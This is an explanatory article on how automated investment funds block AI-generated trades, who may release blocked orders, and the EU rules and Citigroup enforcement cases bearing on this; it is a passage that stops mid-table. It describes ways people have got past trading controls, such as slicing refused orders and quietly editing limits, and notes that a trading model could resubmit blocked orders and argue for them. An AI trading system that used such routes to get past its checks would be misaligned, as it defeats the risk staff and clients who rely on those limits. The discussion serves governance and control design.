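# Sending blocked AI investment decisions to a second human approver

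## How an automated fund blocks its own decisions

An automated fund is an investment fund in which software chooses some or all of the trades. A model processes prices, company accounts, news and other data, and its output becomes an order to buy or sell. Before the order goes to the market, a simpler program called the pre-trade check compares it with the fund's limits, which cap what the fund may hold or trade. If the order would break a limit, the check blocks it.

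People disagree about how an automated fund should be designed to respond after it blocks an order. The fund can treat the refusal as final, or let a named person approve the order. It can also require approval from someone outside the group of people and systems that produced the order, or let additional software decide within limits set by people. In each case, the fund has to weigh the harm a bad order could do against the harm from blocking a good one.

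### The path of one order

Suppose a fund worth €400m has an internal limit of 5% per issuer, so it can hold at most €20m of any one company's securities. It already holds €18m of one company's shares, or 4.5% of the fund, and its model generates an order to buy €6m more. Paying for the shares with cash would leave the fund's value at €400m but raise the holding to €24m, or 6%, so the pre-trade check blocks the order.

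Before that point, a model usually produces a forecast or a score for each security rather than an order. Another program turns these into target weights, the share of the fund that each holding should make up. Here the target is 6.0% and the current weight is 4.5%, so the difference, 1.5% of €400m, gives the €6m purchase. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, describes the same process in trading firms. Some now use deep learning or generative AI to form the trading signal, and conventional algorithms turn the signal into orders, often with no human step in between.

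Once an order passes the check, an execution program usually splits it into smaller pieces to avoid moving the price. Pieces that each pass the check can together exceed the fund's limit. The example fund held €18m in the morning and has €2m of room left under its limit. If the check compared each order only with the morning's holding, three orders of €2m would all pass, but together they would take the fund to €24m. ESMA therefore expects firms to test the original order as well as the pieces, and to keep a running total of the pieces.

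The order then goes to a broker or directly to an exchange through a broker's systems. A broker that offers this direct access must run its own checks, separate from the client's, based on the credit and risk limits it has assigned to that client. Those checks might well catch an order a hundred times too large, but they are unlikely to catch this one, because the broker has no particular reason to know that the fund caps each issuer at 5%, or what else the fund holds. The fund therefore has to enforce the issuer limit itself.

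The check tests only orders, so it misses breaches caused by price changes. A rise of about 12% in the company's share price would push the existing €18m holding above 5% of the fund without anybody trading.

### Who is involved

The operator runs the model, which includes supplying it with data, starting and stopping it, and watching for faults. The portfolio manager is responsible for the fund's investments, though in an automated fund that usually means overseeing a strategy more than picking shares. Risk staff monitor and enforce limits, and do not report to the people who trade. Compliance staff check that the fund meets its obligations under the law and to its clients.

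ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the pre-trade checks together, with help from IT. Risk staff know how much the firm is prepared to lose, compliance staff know the legal constraints, and traders know how their market behaves. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It does not consider an IT department independent either, because IT lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. By the same reasoning, a portfolio manager who supervises the model is poorly placed to check it independently.

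That guidance is non-binding and addresses investment firms, not fund managers as such, so a fund can use its definitions but cannot assume that every expectation applies to it. *Asset Management & Investment Funds* (2026), an update from the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that ESMA has launched a joint review of fund managers' risk management function.

Adding a human approver does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software sets any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises each order. ESMA excludes algorithms that only point a trader to an opportunity, provided the trade is not executed algorithmically. It also excludes software that only routes orders, confirms them or processes trades after execution.

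These arrangements are based on an older principle, separation of duties, in which an organisation splits a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. The textbook example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Banks apply the principle to single transactions under the name maker-checker, where one person enters a transaction and another confirms it. In an automated fund the maker is partly a machine, so it is less clear who counts as another person. The portfolio manager who chose the model's objective and the operator who feeds it data are both on the maker's side, although neither of them typed the order. If either one confirms a blocked order, the maker has checked its own work. The pre-trade check can't serve as the second check either, because it only does arithmetic and maker-checker requires a second judgement.

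### Which limits the firm can waive

The 5% limit in the example could have come from any of three places. The arithmetic would be the same, but who may set the limit aside depends on where it came from.

Some limits come from law, such as the caps on a retail fund's exposure to one issuer. Nobody at the firm can waive these limits. If the law provides an exception, the firm has to show that it applies, which is separate from deciding whether the trade is a good idea.

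Other limits come from the client's mandate, the document that sets out what the manager may do with the client's money. The manager cannot change these limits without the client's agreement. A mandate can also specify which of its terms are flexible. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) built a system of 44 AI agents that proposes a mix of asset classes for a long-term investor. The client's investment policy statement, which governs the system, permits 18 asset classes and caps the portfolio's tracking error, a measure of how far its returns may stray from a benchmark, at 6%. An agent acting as chief risk officer enforces both limits, and the agent that assembles the final portfolio may not breach them. The agents may miss the return target, the 8–12% volatility band or the 25% limit on falls from peak value if they flag the miss to the investment committee.

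In a March 2026 run, the system used that latitude. The recommended portfolio had an expected volatility of 7.54%, below the band, and its largest fall in a simulation over past data was 25.6%, slightly more than the target. Ang and colleagues leave such deviations for the committee to discuss and then approve or reject. Their process ends when people decide on a portfolio, before there is any order to block, so it offers little guidance on a purchase that must go out the same day. But it shows that a client can settle in advance, in writing, which limits leave the manager some discretion.

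The remaining limits are those the firm sets itself. A firm may set them tighter than law or mandate requires, as a margin for error or because its risk staff distrust concentrated positions. It can also relax them if its policy gives someone the authority to do so. If law and mandate would both allow the example fund to hold 6.0% in one company, the 5% is the firm's own limit, and a release is at least possible. If the client had written the same 5% into the mandate, no one at the firm could approve the purchase without going back to the client. A block that reports only "issuer limit exceeded" doesn't show whether the limit comes from law, the mandate or the firm, which is the fact that matters most to whoever has to deal with it.

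### Blocks, releases and limit changes

A hard block is one that the person or system proposing the trade cannot override. A soft block holds an order until the trader dismisses a warning. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory for firms that trade algorithmically and strongly recommends soft ones, set at lower thresholds. The example fund might put a soft block at 4.75% of its value, or €19m. An order for €1.5m would take the holding to €19.5m and trigger the warning, while the hard block at €20m would stop the order for €6m.

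According to ESMA, a block that a trader or the trading desk can override is not a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Soft blocks depend on somebody paying attention, and in 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed a screenful of warnings before a mistaken sale reached the market. An automated fund may have no trader at the screen. If the operator has programmed the system to acknowledge warnings and carry on, a soft block records the warning but doesn't stop the trade.

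After a hard block, the decision is either denied or held. If it is denied, the order for €6m cannot go ahead, but the model may propose a new one, perhaps a purchase of €2m that would bring the holding to exactly €20m. If it is held, it is suspended until someone with authority answers. Holding leaves open the chance to make a good trade, but the share price moves and other orders go through in the meantime, and the facts behind the proposal may no longer be true when the answer comes.

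A firm can let the order through by releasing it or by changing the limit. A release allows one blocked order to proceed and leaves the limit where it was. European rules call for a written procedure when a firm still wants to send an order its checks have blocked. After a release, the example fund would hold 6.0% against a limit of 5%, so the check would block the next purchase of that company's shares, however small. A limit change affects every later order. Raising the limit to 6% would allow the €6m purchase, but it would also raise the maximum holding in every other company in the portfolio from €20m to €24m.

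Changing a limit is more powerful than releasing a blocked decision, and less conspicuous, because someone who can edit the limit never needs to ask for a release. ESMA wants risk and compliance staff involved in any revision of the parameters behind a hard block. It also says traders should not override the block, even with a third party's consent, without a thorough review of those parameters.

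### Why a blocked decision may be right, or wrong

The check can calculate correctly from its inputs and still be wrong about the fund. Suppose the fund sold €4m of the shares this morning and the sale has not yet reached the file that the check reads. The true holding is €14m, and the purchase would bring it to exactly €20m. Or suppose the fund has a €5m short position in the same company through a derivative, which gains when the shares fall. Its net exposure after the purchase would be €19m, or 4.75% of the fund, but a check that counts only shares would leave out the hedge. A client may also have promised €80m that arrives on Thursday, which would bring the fund to €480m and make a €24m holding 5.0% of it.

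None of these excuses is conclusive. The promised money may come late or not at all. The derivative may expire long before the fund sells the shares, and the firm may have deliberately written its limit to ignore hedges because hedges can fail. Stale data is the strongest of the three excuses, but it is better to correct the file and run the check again, which means no one has to release the blocked decision.

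The model can also be wrong. When a company splits each share into two, its share price halves but its value stays the same, so a model that misses the split will mistake the lower price for a bargain. A software fault may send the same purchase order twice. Even if the forecast is reasonable, the position may be too large for the fund to absorb the loss comfortably if the forecast fails. If the company's shares became worthless, the fund would lose 6% of its value instead of the 5% allowed by the limit. The limit on each issuer exists to contain losses when the model is confident but wrong, so the model's confidence is weak evidence for exceeding it.

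The order alone doesn't show which of these cases applies, because it is a €6m purchase in all of them. Whoever decides needs the position file, the derivative contract or the client's letter, and preferably not just the model's account of them.

### How far AI decides trades in late 2026

Software that sets the timing, price or size of orders is widespread, and ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Few asset managers yet use AI that decides what to buy and has the authority to act on that decision.

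The most recent broad figures come from a February 2026 survey of 131 asset managers by the investment consultancy Mercer. *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process, but only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, which draws on the same survey, puts AI decision-making at 6%. It reports that managers use AI mainly for research and signal generation, and that far fewer use it to construct portfolios or execute trades.

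Regulators' surveys show a similar pattern, though their data are older. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 728 firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2025. They reported 836 uses of AI, including 19 in portfolio optimisation and 10 in algorithmic trading, and the survey classed 5% of all uses as having the human out of the loop. Each use counts equally regardless of the money involved, so a chatbot at a small adviser counts as much as a trading model at a large fund. In the Netherlands, AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 78% of 323 firms had no plans to introduce AI agents, systems that act with little or no human intervention, within twelve months. AFM surveyed them in the first half of 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, and 91% of Mercer's respondents expected to use more AI over the coming year.

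Some funds are well ahead of the average in adopting AI. Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that uses AI to develop trading signals and support portfolio construction, now manages more than $900m, up from about $540m a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026) reports on Standard Signal, a New York start-up fund where AI handles every trade. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* found one manager who boasted of replacing his staff with three named agents, but did not find that asset managers in general were giving autonomous agents a place in the hierarchy. Human traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships,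 though their own jobs are at stake.

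## The view that a hard limit should never be released

On the strictest view, nobody at the firm should be able to let an individual order through a hard block, however senior they are and however good the trade looks. Anyone who thinks the limit is wrong can ask the firm to change it, but the order stays blocked in the meantime.

### Why refuse every exception

Requests to release a limit tend to come when the fund's model is unusually confident, when prices are moving fast or when something has broken, rather than during ordinary trading. High confidence may reflect a real bargain or a misread share split, and in a fast market the approver has little time to find out which. A limit that can be released under these conditions gives the fund little protection when it most needs it.

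An approver who is asked to release the example fund's €6m purchase would see one company, one forecast and a price that may be rising, while the loss that the limit guards against is hypothetical. Next month's request will look just as reasonable, and an approver who agreed to 6.0% will struggle to explain why 6.2% is too much. After a year of such approvals, the limit that the fund follows in practice will have risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

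When the firm reviews the limit, it has to decide whether the fund should be allowed to hold up to 6% in any company, not just this one. If risk staff would not accept that, the people who want the trade have to explain how this company is different. If the difference is real, the firm can write it into the rule, perhaps as a higher limit for shares that the fund could sell within a day. The rule then applies to every trade that qualifies, and nobody has to decide on an exception while the price is moving.

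Refusing a blocked trade often costs a diversified fund little. The fund can still buy €2m of the shares, so the block stops only the other €4m. If the model correctly predicts that the shares will beat the rest of the portfolio by 3%, the fund gives up €120,000, or 0.03% of its value. If the company fails, the block saves the fund from losing the other €4m, or 1% of its value. Refusal costs more in a fund that holds only a few large positions, and much more if the blocked trade would have protected the fund from a loss.

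Automation adds a reason to keep the limit in code. A model that proposes trades can also generate arguments for them, and it can resubmit a blocked order indefinitely. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two fleets of language-model agents trading crypto with real money. Constraints in the surrounding software shaped the agents' behaviour more than the written strategies did, and each extra level on a risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in one of those fleets, where software stopped trades that broke policy from reaching the blockchain. It attributes reliability to the whole system around the model. Both studies are more useful for deciding where to put a limit than for deciding who may lift it.

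### What ESMA's briefing asks for

ESMA's February 2026 briefing, the most relevant official guidance, comes close to the strict view. It stems from a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which led ESMA and the national supervisors to review pre-trade controls jointly in 2024. They found that firms' practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing is non-binding, but ESMA encourages supervisors to use it in authorisations and inspections.

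Under ESMA's test, a block is hard if the trading desk cannot override it, directly or indirectly. Editing the block's parameters counts as an override, and so does splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the trading algorithm, so that no one can enter an order above it.

ESMA's briefing requires a review of the block's parameters before any override, even if a third party consents. Supporters of the strict view can read this as sending every dispute to a review of the limit. But the requirement is also consistent with an override after the review, and Article 15(6) of the EU standard on algorithmic trading leaves room for sending some blocked orders. The briefing therefore rules out releases without a review more clearly than it rules out all releases.

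ESMA is less strict about soft blocks, but it recommends requiring traders to take an extra step before dismissing one, such as retyping the order's details. It also wants monitoring staff to see soft blocks as they occur and be alerted when several occur close together.

ESMA addresses slicing through checks on the original "parent" order, the "child" orders cut from it and their running total. Checking the total also guards against a program stuck in a loop, which can send child orders that add up to far more than the parent order.

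Citigroup has had both problems. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's largest banks and investment firms, describes them in its *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank's London trading arm. In January 2021 a software fault switched off a control on duplicate orders, and because the control was off, it raised no alert. In May, Citigroup's systems began sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. By the time Citigroup cancelled the parent order, it had generated 1,066,493 child orders. A rule against releasing hard blocks could not have stopped these duplicates, because the control was not running.

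In the earlier case, from May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, which would move the client's position from another bank. The exchange refused the purchase because it exceeded a €20m limit on single orders, so a Citigroup desk sliced it in two. The first 2,000,000 shares went into the closing auction with no limit on price. The remainder missed the auction, and so did the matching sale, which the exchange had also rejected. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost US$2.7m.

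The exchange's rule capped the size of a single order, so splitting the order into two smaller ones did not break it. Citigroup later automated this practice. A firm that wants to cap its total exposure has to set the limit on that total.

### The Citigroup sale of 2 May 2022

The best-documented failure of overridable blocks happened at the same firm four years later. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, gives a minute-by-minute account of it in its *Final Notice* (2024).

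On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. A trader in London meant to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling US$58m of European shares. The trader's usual spreadsheet tool was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the order system and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order to sell 58 million units of an index priced at about US$7,684 each, a basket of 349 stocks worth US$444bn.

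The trader checked one field to confirm the size. That field should have displayed the quantity multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used minus one as the price. The field therefore displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right apart from the sign. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones. The basket had exceeded a soft block of US$100m on its total value, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed no figure. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and did the latter without reading the whole list.

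The hard blocks still stopped any single stock order above US$2bn or 200 million shares, which removed more than half the basket by value. A last confirmation box then showed the remaining value, about US$196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444bn |
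| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248bn |
| Passed to the execution system | 291 | 196bn |
| Refused there (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | 7bn |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | 189bn |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | 163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6bn |

The regulators' figures differ because they measure at different points in the process. In its press release, the FCA reports US$255bn as blocked and US$189bn as sent to the algorithm, counting the US$7bn refused by the execution system with the US$248bn stopped earlier. The PRA's summary uses the US$196bn that left the order system, which includes that US$7bn.

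The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which limited the damage. Even so, one European index fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader checked a risk screen, expecting the desk to be about US$1.1bn long, meaning it would gain if shares rose. The screen showed a short position of US$800m that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. Citigroup had sold US$1.4bn of shares, and it lost US$48m.

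Two monitoring teams could have caught the sale sooner. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually handled clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts, each for an order above US$25m, and escalated none of them. When the market fell, it telephoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. Software used by a separate risk and controls team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

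The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m, a total of £61.6m after settlement discounts. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Both regulators mainly blamed a missing hard block. From May 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the firm never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire order. A second hard block, which compared an order with a stock's normal trading volume, would also have stopped the entire order, but it covered orders that went straight to market and not those that went through the algorithm.

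This is strong evidence against letting traders override blocks on their own orders. The trader dismissed the warnings and then accepted a confirmation box showing the enormous total, so asking the same person again added very little. The case is weaker evidence against ever releasing a block, because nobody at Citigroup asked a second, independent person to approve the sale.

Citigroup's repairs also show a problem with the strict view. Within two weeks it had cut the hard block on each stock from US$2bn to US$250m and added a US$4bn block on the basket's total value, about 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. The new block would not stop a mistaken basket of US$1.4bn, the amount that reached the market, although the other blocks might catch parts of it. If nobody can release a limit, the firm has to set it high enough for the largest legitimate trade it expects to make, but it could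 set a much lower limit if someone could release it.

### Changing the limit instead

If the only way past a hard block is to change the limit, people under pressure will try to change it. Citigroup's records contain several examples of this going wrong.

One of the controls that operated on 2 May suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup originally set the threshold at 5%. The desk that handled clients' orders raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. The increase may well have been sensible then, but nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 sale, so the emergency setting was still in force two years later. At 15% the control suspended eight orders worth US$2.4bn. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

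On another system, which gave clients price quotes for equity derivatives, traders changed a maximum value limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021. The firm's policy required a risk and compliance council to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but each increase applied to every later quote.

Citigroup's internal auditors found the opposite problem in 2020. A quarterly review had called for a change to one limit, and six months later the technology staff had not made it. A fund that refuses every release needs to review its limits and make the agreed changes promptly, or it will keep blocking good trades long after everyone has agreed that a limit is wrong.

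The law firm Linklaters concludes in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that trading staff should not relax limits without authorisation from independent risk or compliance staff, and that system permissions should ideally prevent them from doing so. Someone must also be responsible for each limit. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, found that many ran their checks on an internal server that orders in breach could not bypass, but some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the checks.

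ESMA expects firms to record their reasons for each setting, support them with quantitative data, and count how often each check blocks an order. If the example fund's 5% limit blocks forty purchases in a quarter and most would have been harmless, risk staff have grounds to reconsider the limit. A single blocked purchase is much weaker evidence, even if the portfolio manager badly wants it.

A firm that raises a limit in the afternoon to let through an order blocked that morning has in effect released the order, and the higher limit also applies to later orders. One remedy is to delay any increase until the next trading day and require the model to propose the trade again from fresh data. The delay would not prevent a bad change, but it would remove the most obvious reason to rush one.

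### Limits that only the law can change

The law sets some limits, so the firm has no choice about them. Retail funds in the EU are commonly UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities), governed by *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). *Article 52*, in ESMA's online rulebook, sets the issuer limits. A UCITS may invest no more than 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. Member States may raise that to 10%, but the fund's holdings in issuers that each exceed 5% must then total no more than 40% of its assets.

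Suppose the example fund is a UCITS in a country that has adopted the 10% limit. A €24m holding in one company, or 6% of the fund, would be legal on its own. But suppose the fund already has seven other holdings of €22m each, totalling €154m. The purchase would take an eighth holding over 5% and bring the total to €178m. That is more than 40% of the fund, or €160m, so the check has to block the order.

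Member States may raise the ceiling to as much as 35% for securities that a government issues or guarantees, and to 25% for covered bonds, which are backed by a pool of assets such as mortgages. Under the directive, only Member States can raise these limits, so a chief risk officer cannot. The limits protect the fund's investors, so a manager's consent to a breach has no legal effect, even if a second manager also consents.

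People at the firm can still correct stale data. Companies in the same corporate group normally count as one issuer, so a check that uses an old ownership file may count two companies that have since separated as one issuer. The law also excuses a fund that exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, or by exercising subscription rights on securities it already owns, though the fund must then prioritize correcting the excess when it sells assets. Neither exception covers an ordinary purchase selected by the model.

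For statutory limits, then, the strict view is simply correct. The real disagreement is about limits that the firm sets for itself.

### When the fund needs to get out

The main objection to the strict view is that a rigid block can trap a fund in a losing position. Suppose the example fund's holding has risen to €24m while losses elsewhere have kept the fund's value at €400m. The model then issues an order to sell €2m of the shares. That would leave €22m, still above the €20m limit, so a check based only on the resulting position would block the sale even though it makes the fund safer.

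Supporters of a strict limit can answer this by exempting trades that reduce risk. Suppose the current position is *x*, the change is *q* and the limit is *L*. The ordinary check passes an order if the size of *x + q*, ignoring its sign, is no greater than *L*. With the exemption, it also passes any order that leaves *x + q* between zero and *x*. The €2m sale passes because €22m lies between zero and €24m. A sale of €46m would fail because it would turn the €24m holding into a €22m short position, which is slightly smaller but is a new bet in the opposite direction.

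Indian derivatives markets already have limits that still let traders reduce their positions. The National Stock Exchange of India puts a trading firm into *Risk Reduction Mode* when it has used 90% of its limit. The exchange cancels the firm's outstanding orders but accepts new ones that reduce open positions. Orders that increase a position must pass a check that the firm has enough collateral. Normal trading resumes when usage drops below 85%. The regulator, SEBI, applies a similar rule to a whole stock. Once positions across the market exceed 95% of the stock's limit, participants may trade only to reduce theirs. The same idea works in an AI trading system. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a personal trading agent whose value caps never block the closing of an option position.

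The check has to calculate whether a trade reduces risk rather than rely on a label from the trader or the model. Citigroup's trader was hedging, and a US$58m sale would have reduced the desk's risk. But an exemption for anything labelled a hedge would also have let through the US$444bn order. A check that compared the order with the exposure being hedged, roughly US$1bn, would have blocked it.

The exemption should also lift only the position limit. Blocks on price and order size still matter when a fund sells, because selling €24m of thinly traded shares at any price can cost more than holding them for another day.

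Some trades reduce one risk and increase another. The fund might protect its €24m holding by buying options that pay out if the shares fall, but this would increase its exposure to the bank selling them. If the fund has already reached its own limit on exposure to that bank, an exemption for trades that reduce issuer risk wouldn't allow the purchase. Usually the fund could use another bank or sell some of the shares instead. But if trading in the shares has stopped and no other bank will quote a price, the fund can't buy the hedge unless the firm allows the limit to be released.

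## The view that a named person may release a blocked order

A firm sets its limits before it knows what markets will do, so a limit will sometimes block a trade that the people who set the limit would have wanted. Supporters of releases think a named person should be able to let that one order through after risk staff have checked it, and should be accountable for the decision.

### Why allow a release

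Suppose a fund limits its exposure to any one bank to 2% of the fund's value, or €8m. It wants to buy options to hedge against falling shares, but it already has €7.5m of exposure to the only bank still quoting a price. The options cost €1m, which the fund would lose if the bank failed, so buying them would take the exposure to €8.5m. The firm could raise the limit to 2.2%, but that would allow more exposure to every other bank too, probably at a bad moment. Releasing the order would let the fund exceed the limit by €0.5m with this one bank, without changing the limit itself. The approver would have to consider more than the first day's exposure, because the bank would owe the fund more as the shares fell.

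A supporter of the strict view would reply that the firm should write the exception into the rule. That works when the situation recurs, as with shares that the fund can sell within a day. But an exception for buying options on suspended shares when only one bank will quote a price might apply once in ten years, and nobody would think to write it before it was needed.

Letting a named person release blocked orders also allows a firm to set tighter limits. Suppose most of the fund's orders are below €3m, but a few times a year it needs to place one for €15m. If nobody can release a blocked order, the limit has to be at least €15m, and a faulty order for €10m will pass. If someone can, the firm can set the limit at €4m. The check then blocks both the faulty order and the few genuine large ones, and a person reviews each of them. That person may release the faulty order by mistake, but under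 the higher limit nobody would have reviewed it.

If people under pressure have no authorised way to release a blocked order, they may bypass the block without authorisation, as Citigroup's desk did when it split an order that an exchange had refused. A release at least identifies who made the decision, and it applies only to that order.

### What Article 15(6) requires

EU law already provides for releases. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), the technical standard for investment firms that trade algorithmically, covers pre-trade controls on order entry. Paragraph 6 requires a firm to have procedures for any order that its checks have blocked but that it "nevertheless wishes to submit". A firm that never wants to submit a blocked order could presumably comply by prohibiting releases in writing, but any other firm has to meet five conditions.

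The procedure must apply to a specific trade. Approval of the example fund's €6m purchase would not cover a purchase of €7m, or the same purchase again tomorrow. A standing permission for everything a trusted model proposes would not qualify either. Paragraph 2 helps to limit the effect of an approval, because the firm must immediately count every order it sends towards its limits. Once the €6m order has gone out, the check can no longer use the morning's holding of €18m.

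A release must also be temporary, but Article 15 sets no maximum length, so the firm has to choose one. Expiry at the end of the day might be soon enough for shares in a large, heavily traded company, but an hour may be too long for shares in a small company whose price has just jumped.

Article 15 also leaves "exceptional circumstances" undefined. A confident forecast shouldn't count, because most of a model's proposals come with one. If the firm releases most of the purchases that its 5% limit blocks, exceeding the limit has become routine rather than exceptional.

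The risk function must verify the release. *General organisational requirements*, the opening part of the same standard, requires risk and compliance staff to know enough about algorithmic trading to follow up alerts, and to have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the trading. A firm too small to have a separate risk function must still verify the release, because Article 9(5) assigns the duty to whichever function does that job instead.

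Finally, a "designated individual of the investment firm" must authorise the release. The firm therefore has to choose someone in advance, and on any ordinary reading an AI agent is not an individual. Oddly, RTS 6 requires less approval to restart a whole strategy, which may send thousands of orders, than to release one blocked order. After a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the trading system must shut itself off, and one designated staff member can switch it back on without any verification by risk staff.

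The wording leaves some doubt about whether the risk function must verify each order or only the procedure for releasing orders. Grammatically, the "procedures and arrangements" need verification and authorisation, so a firm could argue that one vetting by risk staff and one sign-off by a designated individual are enough. But the preceding sentence ties the procedures to a specific trade, which suggests that both steps happen every time. A firm that does both for each release complies on either reading.

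Article 15(6) also doesn't require the designated individual to be independent of the trading desk or different from the person who verifies the release. A head of trading could authorise the €6m purchase if the risk function had verified it. The protection then depends almost entirely on how independent the risk function is.

### Who counts as independent

RTS 6 defines independence in Article 16(2), on real-time trade monitoring. The trader in charge of each algorithm must monitor it, and so must either the risk function or a separate risk control function. This second monitor must not be subordinate to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader.

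ESMA's 2026 briefing makes the test more specific. The risk function must have the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader, and must not be directly involved in the trader's activity. A desk head fails the test because of their place in the hierarchy, and an IT department fails because it lacks the necessary powers and tools.

ESMA wrote this test for monitoring. Extending it to releases is natural because Article 15(6) makes the same risk function responsible for the verification, and Article 1 requires firms to separate trading desks from control staff so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

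At the example fund, an analyst who reports to the portfolio manager would also fail the test. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive would meet the hierarchy requirement, but if that officer helped to tune the model, their direct involvement would be a problem. If the officer can see only the model's own summary of the trade, the firm has not given them the tools to challenge the trade.

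A small firm can get some of this independence by having a third party do the monitoring, which Article 16(2) allows. But if a firm outsources risk management, even to another company in its own group, ESMA expects it to keep a designated internal function that helps set the pre-trade checks. The individual who authorises a release must also belong to the firm.

ESMA expects firms to document the release procedure and what they will do when blocks trigger repeatedly. The response should be proportionate to the disruption that could follow. An alert may lead a firm to stop an algorithm in one security or one market, or to shut it down altogether. If the example fund's model has sent the same blocked order ten times in an hour, the fund may need to decide whether to keep the model running.

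### Reconciling releases with hard blocks

ESMA warns in a briefing against overriding a hard block without thoroughly reviewing the block's parameters, even if a third party consents. Article 15(6) appears to conflict with this warning, but ESMA cites the article in the same briefing when it asks for written procedures on sending orders after a breach.

The law is hard to read as allowing releases only for soft blocks, although that reading would remove the conflict. Traders can dismiss soft blocks on their own, so the risk function and the designated individual would have nothing to do. Article 15(6) also applies to the firm's pre-trade controls generally, and a non-binding briefing cannot narrow a binding regulation.

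More plausibly, ESMA is restricting what traders can do alone. Under Article 15(6), a trader can ask for a release, but the risk function must verify the release and a designated individual must authorise it. The "third party" whose consent is not enough could be a colleague or desk head who agrees without examining the limit.

The review of parameters can also be part of the verification. Before releasing the €6m purchase, risk staff would ask why the limit is 5% and whether that reason applies to this company. They might conclude that 5% is right in general but that this order is a justified exception, and leave the limit unchanged. This interpretation is the safest for a firm because it satisfies both the regulation and the briefing.

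Its drawback is that a thorough review can easily take longer than the price lasts. Staff could do much of the review beforehand by keeping a current note of why each limit exists and what would justify exceeding it. For the bank limit, the note might allow a small excess for a hedge if the bank is sound and no other bank will quote.

An algorithm with the hard limit built in, as ESMA prefers, will not send an order above that limit even if someone has approved it, so a person would have to send the released order through another system. That system needs its own checks. Otherwise, releasing an order from the 5% limit would also remove protection against a wrong price or an extra zero.

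### Blocks at the exchange

An exchange runs its own checks and can still reject an order that a firm has released. Article 20 of Delegated Regulation 2017/584, which appears in the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, requires trading venues to reject an order that breaches a limit. They must also have a procedure for authorising orders above the limit when a member asks. A firm can use that procedure instead of splitting the order.

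As under Article 15(6), the authorisation must be temporary and for exceptional circumstances. But a venue may authorise a set of orders as well as a single one, and Article 20 requires neither verification by a risk function nor a designated individual. The lighter procedure is reasonable because an exchange is mainly protecting orderly trading and has little basis for judging whether an order suits the member who sent it. The exchange's consent therefore gives the fund no evidence about whether the trade is wise.

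Authorising orders as a set helps when the orders are related. Linklaters recommends that monitoring systems link related orders so that staff don't release some without the others, which would affect execution and hedging. If the example fund wanted to buy €6m of shares and a hedge against them, releasing only the shares would leave the fund with an unhedged position that nobody had proposed.

### Who has to follow these rules

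Most funds are not directly subject to Article 15(6) of RTS 6, because RTS 6 applies to investment firms under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities trading, which exempts investment funds and their managers. However, an exempt fund or manager that is a member of an exchange must still follow MiFID II's core provisions on algorithmic trading. The table applies ESMA's explanation of responsibility to four arrangements.

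| How the fund trades | Who has to comply with RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| The manager's model generates orders and an investment firm's algorithms execute them | The firm that executes them |
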